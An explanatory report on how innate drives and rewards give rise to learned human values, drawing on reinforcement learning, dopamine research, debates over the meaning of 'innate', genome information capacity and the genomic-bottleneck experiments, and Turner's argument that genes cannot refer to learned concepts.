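# Innate and Learned Human Values, and Whether Values Can Be Recovered from Innate Rewards

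## Innate drives, rewards and learned values

Human values are the things people pursue or protect for their own sake, such as a friendship, a faith, a fair trial or a family recipe. People aren't born with most of them, since newborns don't know what a trial or a recipe is. But food and warmth feel good to infants, and hunger and pain feel bad, without anyone teaching them so. How adult values develop from this innate starting point is an old question in psychology and philosophy and a newer one in neuroscience and AI research. Part of the question is how much of what people care about is specified by the genome and how much comes from learning and culture. The more ambitious part is whether someone who knew what is innate could work out the values that develop from it.

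"Reward", "value" and "innate" each have several meanings, and people switch between them without noticing. Using one example throughout helps to keep the meanings distinct.

### A lamb stew

Nora, aged four, comes in cold and hungry, and her grandfather gives her a bowl of lamb stew. It is hot, salty and fatty, and eating it feels good. Innate circuits produce this response, and it changes what she will do next time. A signal that innate circuitry produces and that trains behaviour is a *primary reward*. It arises from an *innate drive*, a genetically specified disposition to find certain states rewarding or aversive. The reward depends on the state of her body as well as on the stew, so the same bowl would be much less rewarding after a large lunch.

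Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, these could not be an animal's only rewards. They would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, and an animal that waited for them would probably die first. Food, warmth, play and exploration provide rewards early and often, and an animal that pursues them tends to survive.

A few Sundays later, Nora brightens at the smell of frying onions, well before she gets any food. She has learned that the smell, which isn't itself nourishing, comes before stew, and this prediction of reward now brings her to the kitchen and keeps her there.

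Thirty years later, Nora cooks the stew every spring on the anniversary of her grandfather's death. She follows his recipe, including a step that makes no difference, and she has taught it to her son. Even if she lost her sense of taste, she would be sorry to see the custom end. She understands what she cares about through concepts like "my grandfather", "our family" and "keeping something going", none of which she was born with. They belong to her *world model*, the learned concepts and predictions that a brain uses to represent its surroundings. From here on, a *value* means something a person pursues or protects for its own sake, as that person understands it.

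The early bowls of stew presumably helped form the later custom, along with the grandfather's company and a culture that honours its dead. William James proposed a general version of this idea in 1890. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts that he credited humans with some forty instincts, more than any other animal, and wrote that "most instincts are implanted for the sake of giving rise to habits". James also thought the instincts faded once the habits were in place, which doesn't fit this case well because Nora still gets hungry at thirty-four.

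### Reward functions, value functions and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, gives part of this story an exact form. An agent finds itself in a situation *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward and lands in a new situation. Its policy is its way of choosing actions. The *reward function* R(s, a) is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action. The *value function*, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is the total reward to expect from a starting situation under a given policy π:

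V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen, given how the agent behaves and how the world responds. A learner rarely knows this average and has to estimate it. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, does so by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it. The gap between them is the *prediction error*:

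δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimate for the next situation and V(s) is the estimate for the current one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant rewards less weight. The learner then moves its estimate slightly towards the new evidence, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α sets the speed of learning. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) gives the same rule for pairs of situation and action.

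In a numerical version of the stew example, eating the stew gives a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. Each evening has two moments, the smell of onions and then the bowl on the table, and every value estimate starts at 0.

- On the first Sunday the step from smell to bowl brings no error. Eating brings an error of 10, so the estimate for the bowl rises to 5.
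- On the second Sunday the step from smell to bowl brings an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, though Nora has not yet eaten anything. The estimate for the smell rises to 2.25. Eating now brings an error of only 5.
- After many Sundays the bowl stands at about 10 and the smell at about 9, and the errors have all but vanished. If the bowl then turns out to be empty, the error is −10.

With learning, the signal that things are better than expected moves from the meal to the smell that predicts it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value jumps suddenly but predictably, the earlier situations were undervalued.

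A reward function and a value function are different kinds of thing. Nora's innate circuitry supplies the rule that fat and warmth are good when she is hungry and cold, and that rule can stay the same while her value estimates change every week. A child with the same rule in another kitchen would learn to get excited by different smells. The two functions are easy to confuse. Murphy describes the reward function as measuring "the value of performing an action in a given state", a few words before introducing the value function as something else.

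Nora's *value*, the custom she wants to keep, is a third thing. It may be a kind of value function that estimates how much pride, comfort and company the anniversary will bring. But she says she would keep the custom even if it brought none of these, and on some accounts, including shard theory, past rewards can create a motive without becoming what the person is after. The definitions rightly leave open whether her value is such an estimate.

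### What dopamine has to do with it

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported something very like δ in the brains of macaques. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired more when the monkeys received juice unexpectedly. Once a visual signal reliably preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice, as *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes. When expected juice failed to come, their firing dropped. These responses closely match the arithmetic in the stew example. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that 55 to 80 per cent of recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way.

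A later experiment tested whether the signal causes learning. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts food, it ordinarily learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue, apparently because the artificial burst replaced the missing surprise.

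On this account, dopamine is a teaching signal, and the popular idea of it as the brain's pleasure chemical is misleading. A stew that Nora fully expects may taste as good as ever but cause no dopamine burst. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, dopamine neurons respond in the same kind of way to a predictive stimulus as to the reward itself, apart from the effect of discounting. Recordings of these neurons alone would therefore not be enough to tell whether Nora was responding to an innate reward or a learned predictor.

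The simple theory also has serious gaps. Many dopamine neurons do not show the pattern. In some tasks dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which a modified version of the basic equation can predict but the original does not. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case, since it found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. Nora, too, learns many things that no reward marks out, such as where the spoons are. Dudhabhate and Costa think that the field will either improve the temporal difference account a good deal or abandon it. The broader idea that brains learn from failed predictions looks much safer than the claim that dopamine carries only reward errors.

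### What "innate" means

So far "innate" has loosely meant "unlearned". In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings, including present at birth, shared by the whole species, adapted by evolution and not learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions and thought eight of them workable. Confusing these meanings can lead to bad inferences. For example, a researcher may find a trait in newborns, call it innate, and then treat it as hard to change, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

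*Present at birth* is the easiest meaning of *innate* to check, but the least useful here. It excludes traits that emerge at puberty, even though nobody teaches them. Early traits can also depend heavily on experience, as Bateson showed for imprinting, the process by which young birds become attached to a parent.

A second meaning of "innate" is *not acquired by psychological learning*. In *Nativism in Cognitive Science* (2002) and related papers, Samuels develops the view that a trait is innate when psychological processes such as perception, inference and conditioning cannot explain how a person acquired it, and the explanation must come from another science, usually biology. The railway worker Phineas Gage reportedly acquired a new personality when an iron rod went through his brain. He did not learn it, but nobody would call it innate. To exclude such cases, Samuels adds that the trait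 must develop under conditions normal for the species. Critics reply that "normal" is hard to define.

Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, thinks "innate" can simply mean "not learned". Brain injuries aren't counterexamples, because they were never part of the dispute between nativists and empiricists. Both camps accept that people have some innate equipment, since something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't. They disagree about whether people's innate learning systems are mostly general-purpose or mostly built for particular subjects, such as language. The same applies to values, so a thoroughgoing empiricist about Nora's custom can still accept that she has an innate liking for fat.

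The third meaning is *developing reliably across environments*, or canalisation. The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a grooved slope, where a deeper groove makes the ball harder to knock off course. For the philosopher André Ariew, a trait is innate to the degree that its development reaches the same end despite changes in the environment. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery object that there is no single scale for measuring this degree. For example, what other males sing has little effect on how a male cowbird's song develops, but the responses of females shape it a good deal. Whether the song counts as innate therefore depends on which part of the environment one varies.

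A trait can also develop reliably and still be learned. Stephen Stich's example is the belief that water quenches thirst, which people hold everywhere and presumably learn from drinking. Ariew answers that universality is only evidence of canalisation, and that one has to look at the developmental process itself. A universal value could likewise be learned. People in every society might be fond of those who raised them, for example, because every childhood teaches this fondness.

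The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had a more basic complaint, which was that calling behaviour "innate" seems to explain it and so discourages people from investigating how it develops. In 1953 he attacked the work of Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Lorenz and his colleague Niko Tinbergen identified innate behaviour partly by raising animals in isolation. If a songbird that had never heard its species' song sang it anyway, they considered the song innate. Lehrman replied that such an experiment shows only that the animal didn't need the particular things withheld. Newly hatched chicks, for instance, peck without instruction, which looks like clear evidence of instinct. But Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* recounts that Lehrman cited work by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who traced the pecking to head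 movements that the embryo's own heartbeat sets off inside the egg. Kuo may have been wrong about chicks, but someone content to call pecking innate would have had no reason to look for its origins inside the egg.

Tinbergen largely came to agree, and by 1963 he called the term "heuristically harmful". Hailman (1969), in *How an Instinct is Learned*, found that the feeding behaviour of gull chicks, another supposed instinct, is incomplete at hatching and depends strongly on experience to develop normally. In 1965 Lorenz conceded that no whole behaviour is innate, but he still argued that behaviour fits the environment and that the information behind that fit must come either from natural selection or from the individual's own learning. Browne supports this with a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, male sticklebacks have had black bellies for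 about 8,000 years, yet females given a choice still picked a red-bellied male five times out of six. They can hardly have learned this preference from the males around them.

Lehrman was asking how a behaviour develops, and Lorenz was asking where its fit to the environment comes from, so both can be right. From here on, this report uses "innate" in Samuels's sense, for a drive or reaction that develops under ordinary human conditions without psychological learning. It need not be present at birth, fixed for life or independent of the environment. Lehrman's caution still applies, because an innate drive also has a developmental history, and calling it innate does not explain that history.

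### What recovering values could mean

Someone trying to recover Nora's values might be looking for *what is rewarded*, the output of her innate circuitry. That list would include salt and fat when she is hungry, warmth when she is cold, and perhaps the company of people she is attached to. It would be much the same for every child on her street and would not include her grandfather specifically.

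They might instead want *what she actually pursues*. The formal tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. But behaviour mixes what a person values with habit, mistakes and lack of options. Hers would include the anniversary dinner, but also the crisps she eats at midnight and regrets, and the job she keeps because she has found no other.

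Or they might want *what she would endorse on reflection*. Say Nora reads about how farms raise and slaughter lambs, and it troubles her. She might switch to lentils and decide that she is still keeping the custom, or she might keep the lamb and accept the discomfort. Thirty years of dinners are not enough to tell which she would choose. Her answer could depend on the order in which she encounters the arguments.

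Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. The value function depends on the agent's policy and the world's responses as well as the agent's rewards, so a complete list of Nora's innate rewards would not determine even her expectations, let alone her customs. One would also need to know how she learns and what kitchen she grew up in. Getting from her pursuits to her considered judgement also requires an account of what counts as reflecting well, which no reward function contains.

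Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up these questions because human evolution seems to involve a version of their problem. The genome influences what people value without having access to the concepts they learn. DNA can't specify in advance where a brain will store "grandfather", yet people come to care about their grandfathers. If researchers understood how that happens, they might be able to influence what an artificial learner values in a similar way.

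## How much information the genome can carry

Any innate drive has to develop from instructions in the genome, which also encodes the liver, the skeleton and the immune system. The genome's capacity is limited, but people can easily overestimate what that limit proves about human values.

### From base pairs to megabytes

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and picking one out of four takes two bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* lists 3,054,815,472 base pairs for the 22 ordinary chromosomes and the X, and the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. The capacity is then

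3.1 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The second strand of the DNA adds no information, because each base determines its partner. The copy of the genome from the other parent adds very little, because the two copies are nearly identical. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, gives the often-quoted size of 3 gigabytes. That figure is right for a text file, which uses one byte (eight bits) per letter, but it overstates the information by a factor of four.

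Most of the 775 megabytes probably holds no instructions. Selection doesn't preserve bases that can mutate freely without affecting survival or reproduction. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimated how much selection does preserve by comparing the genomes of pairs of mammals and measuring the stretches of DNA between successive insertions or deletions. Where DNA mutates freely, the lengths of these stretches follow a predictable distribution, but real genomes have far more long stretches than it predicts. From that excess, the paper estimated that selection protects 8.2 per cent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. The 8.2 per cent is 253 million bases, or about 63 megabytes.

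Newer estimates are similar or somewhat higher. The Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and found at least 332 million protected bases, or 83 megabytes (Ponting 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*). Di, Ramesh and colleagues used variation among living people to infer that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the noncoding genome, the part that doesn't code for proteins (2025, *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*).

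The ENCODE project, which catalogued biochemical activity along the genome, put the functional share much higher, at about 80 per cent. Rands and colleagues object that "function" defined this way depends on which experiments someone happens to run. Zoonomia's data support this objection, since 88 per cent of the 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA showed no sign of conservation. Selection is also the better test here, because a drive that evolution shaped must depend on DNA that selection acted on.

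So the working part of the genome holds roughly 60 to 80 megabytes. This is an overestimate, because many protected bases tolerate some substitutions and so carry less than two bits each. Only some of this information concerns the brain. Patel asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, how many bases go into the brain's innate circuits. Marblestone did not have a figure, but pointed out that much of the genome is needed just to have a working cell, as it is in yeast.

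### The size of a full wiring list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the information the genome can hold with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. The calculation assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections (synapses) each. Recording a synapse requires identifying the receiving neuron among the 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits.

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

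In *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, Zador's colleague Alexei Koulakov made the same kind of estimate for the cortex alone, the folded outer sheet of the brain. With N = 10¹⁰ neurons and s = 10⁴ synapses each, N × s × log₂ N comes to about 400 terabytes, or some 45 years of high-definition video. This is surprisingly close to the figure for the whole brain, but both estimates use round numbers, and Zador's 1,000 synapses per neuron is a minimum. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper by Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024), puts the cortex at about 260 terabytes.

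Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and puts it at six orders of magnitude or more. The 460 terabytes is about 600,000 times the genome's full 775 megabytes, slightly less than Zador's figure, and about 7 million times the 63 megabytes under selection.

A genome can have enough room to list every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table marking every possible pair as connected or unconnected would take 302² ≈ 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

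The figure of 37 bits per synapse assumes that any neuron might connect to any other, with no pattern. Wiring that follows a pattern takes far fewer bits to describe. Zador's example is the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which is enough to specify a grid of any size. *The molecular basis for the development of neural maps* (Wei, Tsigankov and Koulakov, 2013) describes a more realistic case in the visual system, where chemical gradients and the neurons' own activity together determine the connections.

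*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* draws the stronger conclusion that the brain's wiring must be far simpler than its raw size suggests. The argument rests on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's result that a program cannot produce anything more complex than the program and its data together. The conclusion is right for whatever the genome determines by itself. But an adult brain has also had decades of experience, and chance plays a part in its development, so its wiring can contain a great deal of information that was never in the genome, such as Nora's knowledge of the stew recipe.

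The bottleneck therefore prevents the genome from listing the brain's connections one by one. How much innate ability the genome can encode depends on how compactly it can describe useful circuits.

### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller one represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the chemical tags on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network, so only the small network's parameters have to pass from one generation to the next.

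Training runs in rounds:

1. Train the large network on its task for a while.
2. Train the small network to predict the resulting connection strengths from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the small network's predictions, and begin again.

After 500 rounds on the image tasks, the group tested the large network exactly as the small one had generated it, with no further training. Formally, they were looking for a genome G that minimises

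J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the large network's error at "birth", H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct at birth | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
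| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections scores about 10 per cent on either task. The digit network's accuracy also fell to chance when the group shuffled the generated connections, so the small network had encoded their arrangement as well as their general statistics.

The method also worked for learning from reward. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters, compressed 3,570-fold, played almost perfectly from its first game. A much smaller network of 6,092 parameters, compressed 4.9-fold, controlled a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah and ran well from the start. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. The compressed versions ran normally, and they adapted faster when the group made gravity 50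 per cent stronger.

A genome trained on digits was slightly worse than no genome for learning to recognise clothes, but one trained on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers, cutting the training from about twenty passes through the data to one. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which in image networks typically detect simple features. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. On the original task, compression gave networks better initial performance but did not make them learn faster.

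These results show that a network can inherit real skill from a highly compressed description. But the best compression was a few thousandfold, and fitting the brain's full wiring list into the genome would take at least several hundred thousandfold. Artificial networks are also easy to compress. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that simple pruning can remove 90 per cent of a network's parameters with little loss. However, the genome only needs to specify the part of the adult brain that isn't learned.

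The method also differs importantly from evolution because what the large network learns in its "lifetime" feeds directly into the genome, whereas animals do not pass on learned connections in their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and expect natural selection to have a similar effect eventually.

Early versions of this work were circulating by 2020, and other groups soon varied what passes through the bottleneck. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the idea to the rules by which connections change, so the network inherits a way of learning. *Complex computation from developmental priors* starts from how development turns a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome encodes a probability distribution for each connection, which is closer to biology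 because real development is partly random.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) grew a network by duplicating a module of 20 to 80 neurons each time a memory task got harder, much as evolution can duplicate and reuse a genetic program. A small generator network supplied only the connections between modules. When they trained those connections directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the difficulty of the task and to the square of the module size. With the generator, the number stayed almost constant as the task got harder. Networks with small modules also coped better with random damage to their connections if a generator had produced those connections.

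### Room for instincts and rewards

Animals show that compressed instructions can produce elaborate behaviour. A spider can build a web soon after birth, a colt walks within hours, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine even if they have never met a fox. In Zador's most striking example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The fostering result makes it very likely that the difference between the species is genetic. Lehrman's objection to isolation experiments still applies, because fostering removes only the parents' example and doesn't explain how the behaviour develops.

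Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to show why selection would favour this. If c is the share of situations an animal handles correctly and α is the danger of a mistake, the chance of being alive shrinks at each step:

p(t+1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c)]

With α = 0.1, an animal that gets 94 per cent of situations right has a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. One that gets 10 per cent right has a 39 per cent chance, unless it learns quickly. The model doesn't explain why mammals have such a long helpless infancy. Zador calls humans an outlier in how long they spend learning, so web-spinning is a poor guide to how much of human behaviour is innate. It does show that the bottleneck is no obstacle in principle.

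Many innate abilities seem to be partial. Monkeys that grow up without seeing any faces still prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Nora's genome could similarly have made faces interesting to her without containing any information about her grandfather's face.

Rewards may take even less space than skills. Patel suggests that evolution's main contribution to human intelligence might be a set of perhaps a thousand reward functions, each about as long as a line of Python code. At 60 characters per line, they would take up 60 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the DNA under selection.

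This estimate is too low, because a line of code usually relies on other code. "If a spider is close, flinch" is short only if something already detects spiders. The BeamRider result gives a rough idea of how much information a detector might need. At 3,570-fold compression, the genome had about 900 parameters, or 3.7 kilobytes at four bytes each, and the network it generated could read a screen and play the game. A thousand genomes of that size would take 3.7 megabytes, or about 6 per cent of the DNA under selection. The comparison is loose, since cells don't store numbers this way, but the program would still fit even if 3.7 megabytes were several times too low.

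We therefore can't use the genome's capacity to tell whether people have ten innate rewards or a thousand. A thousand would fit under any of the estimates of the working genome's size, so it doesn't matter much which estimate is right.

### Where the detail goes

Marblestone thinks there is evidence about which parts of the brain use most of the genome's detail. He relies on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. The *Learning Subsystem*, chiefly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with a learning algorithm and almost no useful content. The *Steering Subsystem*, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified reactions and rewards.

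Marblestone argues that a learning system takes little information to describe because its structure repeats. The code for an artificial network with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three. An innate reaction, such as flinching when something small and dark skitters towards the body, requires particular neurons to connect without any experience to guide them. Most likely, the two kinds of neuron carry matching surface proteins and form a synapse when they touch, which requires distinct cell types. If Byrnes's division is right, there should be many more cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex, and Marblestone told Patel that recent surveys of the brain show this.

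The surveys sort cells by which genes are active in them. In 2023, Yao and colleagues published an atlas that divides about four million mouse brain cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 5,322 clusters. They found that the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex, but that its types resemble one another more closely. The same year, Siletti and colleagues sampled more than three million cell nuclei from three human donors and found 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were especially diverse. Both atlases broadly support Marblestone's claim about where the diversity is.

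The inference from diverse cells to innate rewards is much weaker. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, swallowing, body temperature, hormones and eye movements, which may all need specialised cells but don't have to involve rewards. Even an innate reaction doesn't have to train behaviour. The number of cell types also depends on how finely the data are divided, so counts for the same mouse brains range from 34 to 5,322.

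The cortex could also contain innate content despite its low diversity of cell types. Chemical gradients can make neurons of the same type connect differently depending on where they are, as in the visual maps that Wei and colleagues describe. The networks in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments inherited their abilities through combinations of tags, without a separate cell type for each ability. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody yet knows how most of these subcortical cells connect or what they do. To show that one of them produces a reward, researchers would have to activate it and see whether the animal learns to seek or avoid whatever was happening at the time.

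### How quickly selection can add information

Only about a tenth of the genome is under selection, so physical space can't be the main constraint on evolution. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human genome, but apparently doesn't need the extra DNA for a more complicated brain. The rate at which selection can add useful information to DNA may be a tighter limit.

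Selection adds information by removing some variants and keeping others. If exactly the worse half of each generation fails to reproduce, selection narrows the possibilities by a factor of two, which is one bit. Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A speed limit for evolution* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that the information a species expresses in its bodies and behaviour can grow by at most a few bits per generation, and that the brain's share is a small fraction of a bit. Worden estimates that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain by no more than 5 kilobytes of genetic design, which is about 0.13 bits per generation over the roughly 300,000 generations since the two lineages separated.

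Five kilobytes is about 80 lines of Patel's imaginary reward program. If Worden is right, evolution could not have added a long list of new social drives for humans alone. It would have had to adjust what was already there, for example by strengthening an existing reward or connecting it to a different detector.

Later work casts doubt on Worden's limit. The physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook that sex greatly raises the rate at which a population can gain information, because it combines good variants from different parents in one child. In his idealised model, a population without sex gains about one bit per generation, while a sexual one can gain on the order of the square root of its genome size in bits. For the 500 million or so bits under selection in humans, that would be about 22,000 bits per generation, which is too high to be a practical limit over 300,000 generations.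 In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik derived a more general bound, under which the rate cannot exceed the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, a measure of how strongly fitness differs between individuals. They also found that it takes much less selection to maintain a bit of information when many weakly selected positions in the genome share it.

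Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the functional noncoding DNA has been gained or lost in about 130 million years. At that rate, about 3 or 4 per cent of it, up to 2 megabytes, has become functional since humans and chimpanzees diverged. This is far more than 5 kilobytes, but that total is for the whole body, and much of it may have replaced older DNA with the same function.

Humans may therefore have evolved many social drives of their own, but reusing older ones would have been easier, and Marblestone thinks few genes separate humans from chimpanzees. These limits barely constrain drives that humans share with other mammals, such as the attachment between mothers and infants, because selection had many millions of years longer to build those drives.

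## Whether the genome can refer to learned concepts

A thousand short reward rules would fit in the genome, but each rule also needs an input. "Reward the child for eating fat when hungry" can use signals from the tongue and gut. "Reward the child for making her grandfather proud" would need a signal that comes on when she does so, but her genome was fixed before she had any concept of a grandfather. The genome might therefore have room to describe such a rule but no way to connect it to the right concept.

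### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot make this connection directly. In his opening example, an engineer wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn its own world model, which will presumably contain something like the human concept of a tree, and the engineer would like a reward rule that looks up this concept and counts the trees. But the engineer has to write the rule before training, when nobody can tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

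Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with a human concept such as death:

1. People learn the concept of death. The brain doesn't start with it, because the world model is probably in the cortex and the cortex probably starts with random connections.
2. The concept doesn't form in a predictable place or a predictable code. Even the general area that handles language varies from person to person.
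3. A hardwired circuit needs a predictable input, since the genome has to specify what the circuit connects to.
4. The genome therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise. So it cannot use such a circuit to make people afraid of death.

This obstacle is called *information inaccessibility*. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about family, who has higher status, cheating on a partner or being scammed. It also applies to any built-in procedure for keeping values stable as concepts change, such as one that lets people keep loving dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells.

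The argument does not apply to signals from the senses. The nerve cells of the retina are in a known place, so the genome could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. But such a detector responds to a pattern of light, so it would respond to a photograph of a baby but not to someone thinking about a baby in the dark.

If Turner is right, the innate contribution to human values is fairly simple. It consists of rewards based on accessible signals, the broad layout of the brain, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Turner claims only that the genome contains no detector for a learned concept itself, and doesn't deny that genes influence values. The genome helps to specify the whole adult brain indirectly, much as an engineer's training method and data indirectly specify a trained network.

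An appendix presents the options as a trilemma, in which at least one of these must be true:

- The genome overcame information inaccessibility, and AI researchers could overcome it too.
- The genome overcame it by some method that AI researchers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human concepts and mental events.

Turner favoured the last option and at first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. A conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised Turner's estimate to about 8 per cent for the claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 the estimate fell to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate". This criticism was a weak reason to lower the estimate, because Lehrman's example, the pecking of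 chicks, doesn't involve a learned concept. By October 2024 the estimate had risen to 30 per cent because of an experiment on where artificial networks store what they learn.

### Does the cortex start without content?

Byrnes claims that the Learning Subsystem starts with almost no useful content, and calls this *learning from scratch*. The claim is close to Turner's first premise. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes supports it with general considerations about how the brain works, data on newborns, the uniformity of the cortex, and pattern separation, a wiring pattern that may pass incoming signals through randomly connected cells. If it does, the circuits that receive the scrambled signals have to learn what each one means, because that knowledge cannot be built in.

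Fruit flies are a good example of such scrambling. In *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013) traced the connections that carry smells to the fly's main centre for learning about them. They found no pattern in the inputs each cell received. A cell there has no fixed meaning across flies, so the genome could not usefully connect it to "flee" or "approach". It is much less certain that the human cortex works this way, and Byrnes isn't sure whether learning from scratch is a mainstream view.

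The argument from uniformity goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who pointed out in the 1970s that the cortex has much the same layered structure whether it handles sight, touch or movement. He proposed that it performs the same basic operation everywhere. If so, its regions differ mainly because they receive different inputs, which would leave little room for innate knowledge about particular subjects. But even Jeff Hawkins, a prominent supporter of this idea, accepts that regions vary. Patel asked Marblestone whether the cortex runs one universal learning algorithm, and Marblestone answered "we don't know".

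Experiments on ferrets tested how much the function of a brain region depends on its input. Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they were arranged in a less orderly way than in the visual cortex. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested what the animals perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets treated it as a light, though their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

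In people born blind, the visual cortex takes part in other tasks. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) reports that parts of it respond to spoken sentences in much the same way as the usual language areas. This would be surprising if evolution had filled this tissue with detailed knowledge about sight.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute this reading in *Against cortical reorganisation*. After reviewing the classic cases, they argue that a brain area never takes on a truly new function, and that its existing connections and abilities become stronger or easier to detect. Their argument weakens the claim that any patch of cortex can learn anything. It gives less support to the claim that the patch contained concepts from the start, because an ability to pick out patterns in space or time could be useful for both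 sight and language.

There is good evidence that the cortex isn't blank in every respect. Early in development, chemical signals divide it into areas. In *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001) changed where one of these signals came from in mouse embryos. This shifted the boundaries between areas, and a second source at the back of the cortex produced a partial second copy of the area that maps the whiskers. The result is compatible with learning from scratch, which allows for innate architecture. It also shows that genes can give different parts of the cortex different identities, which lends some support to the idea that a learned concept could have a predictable location.

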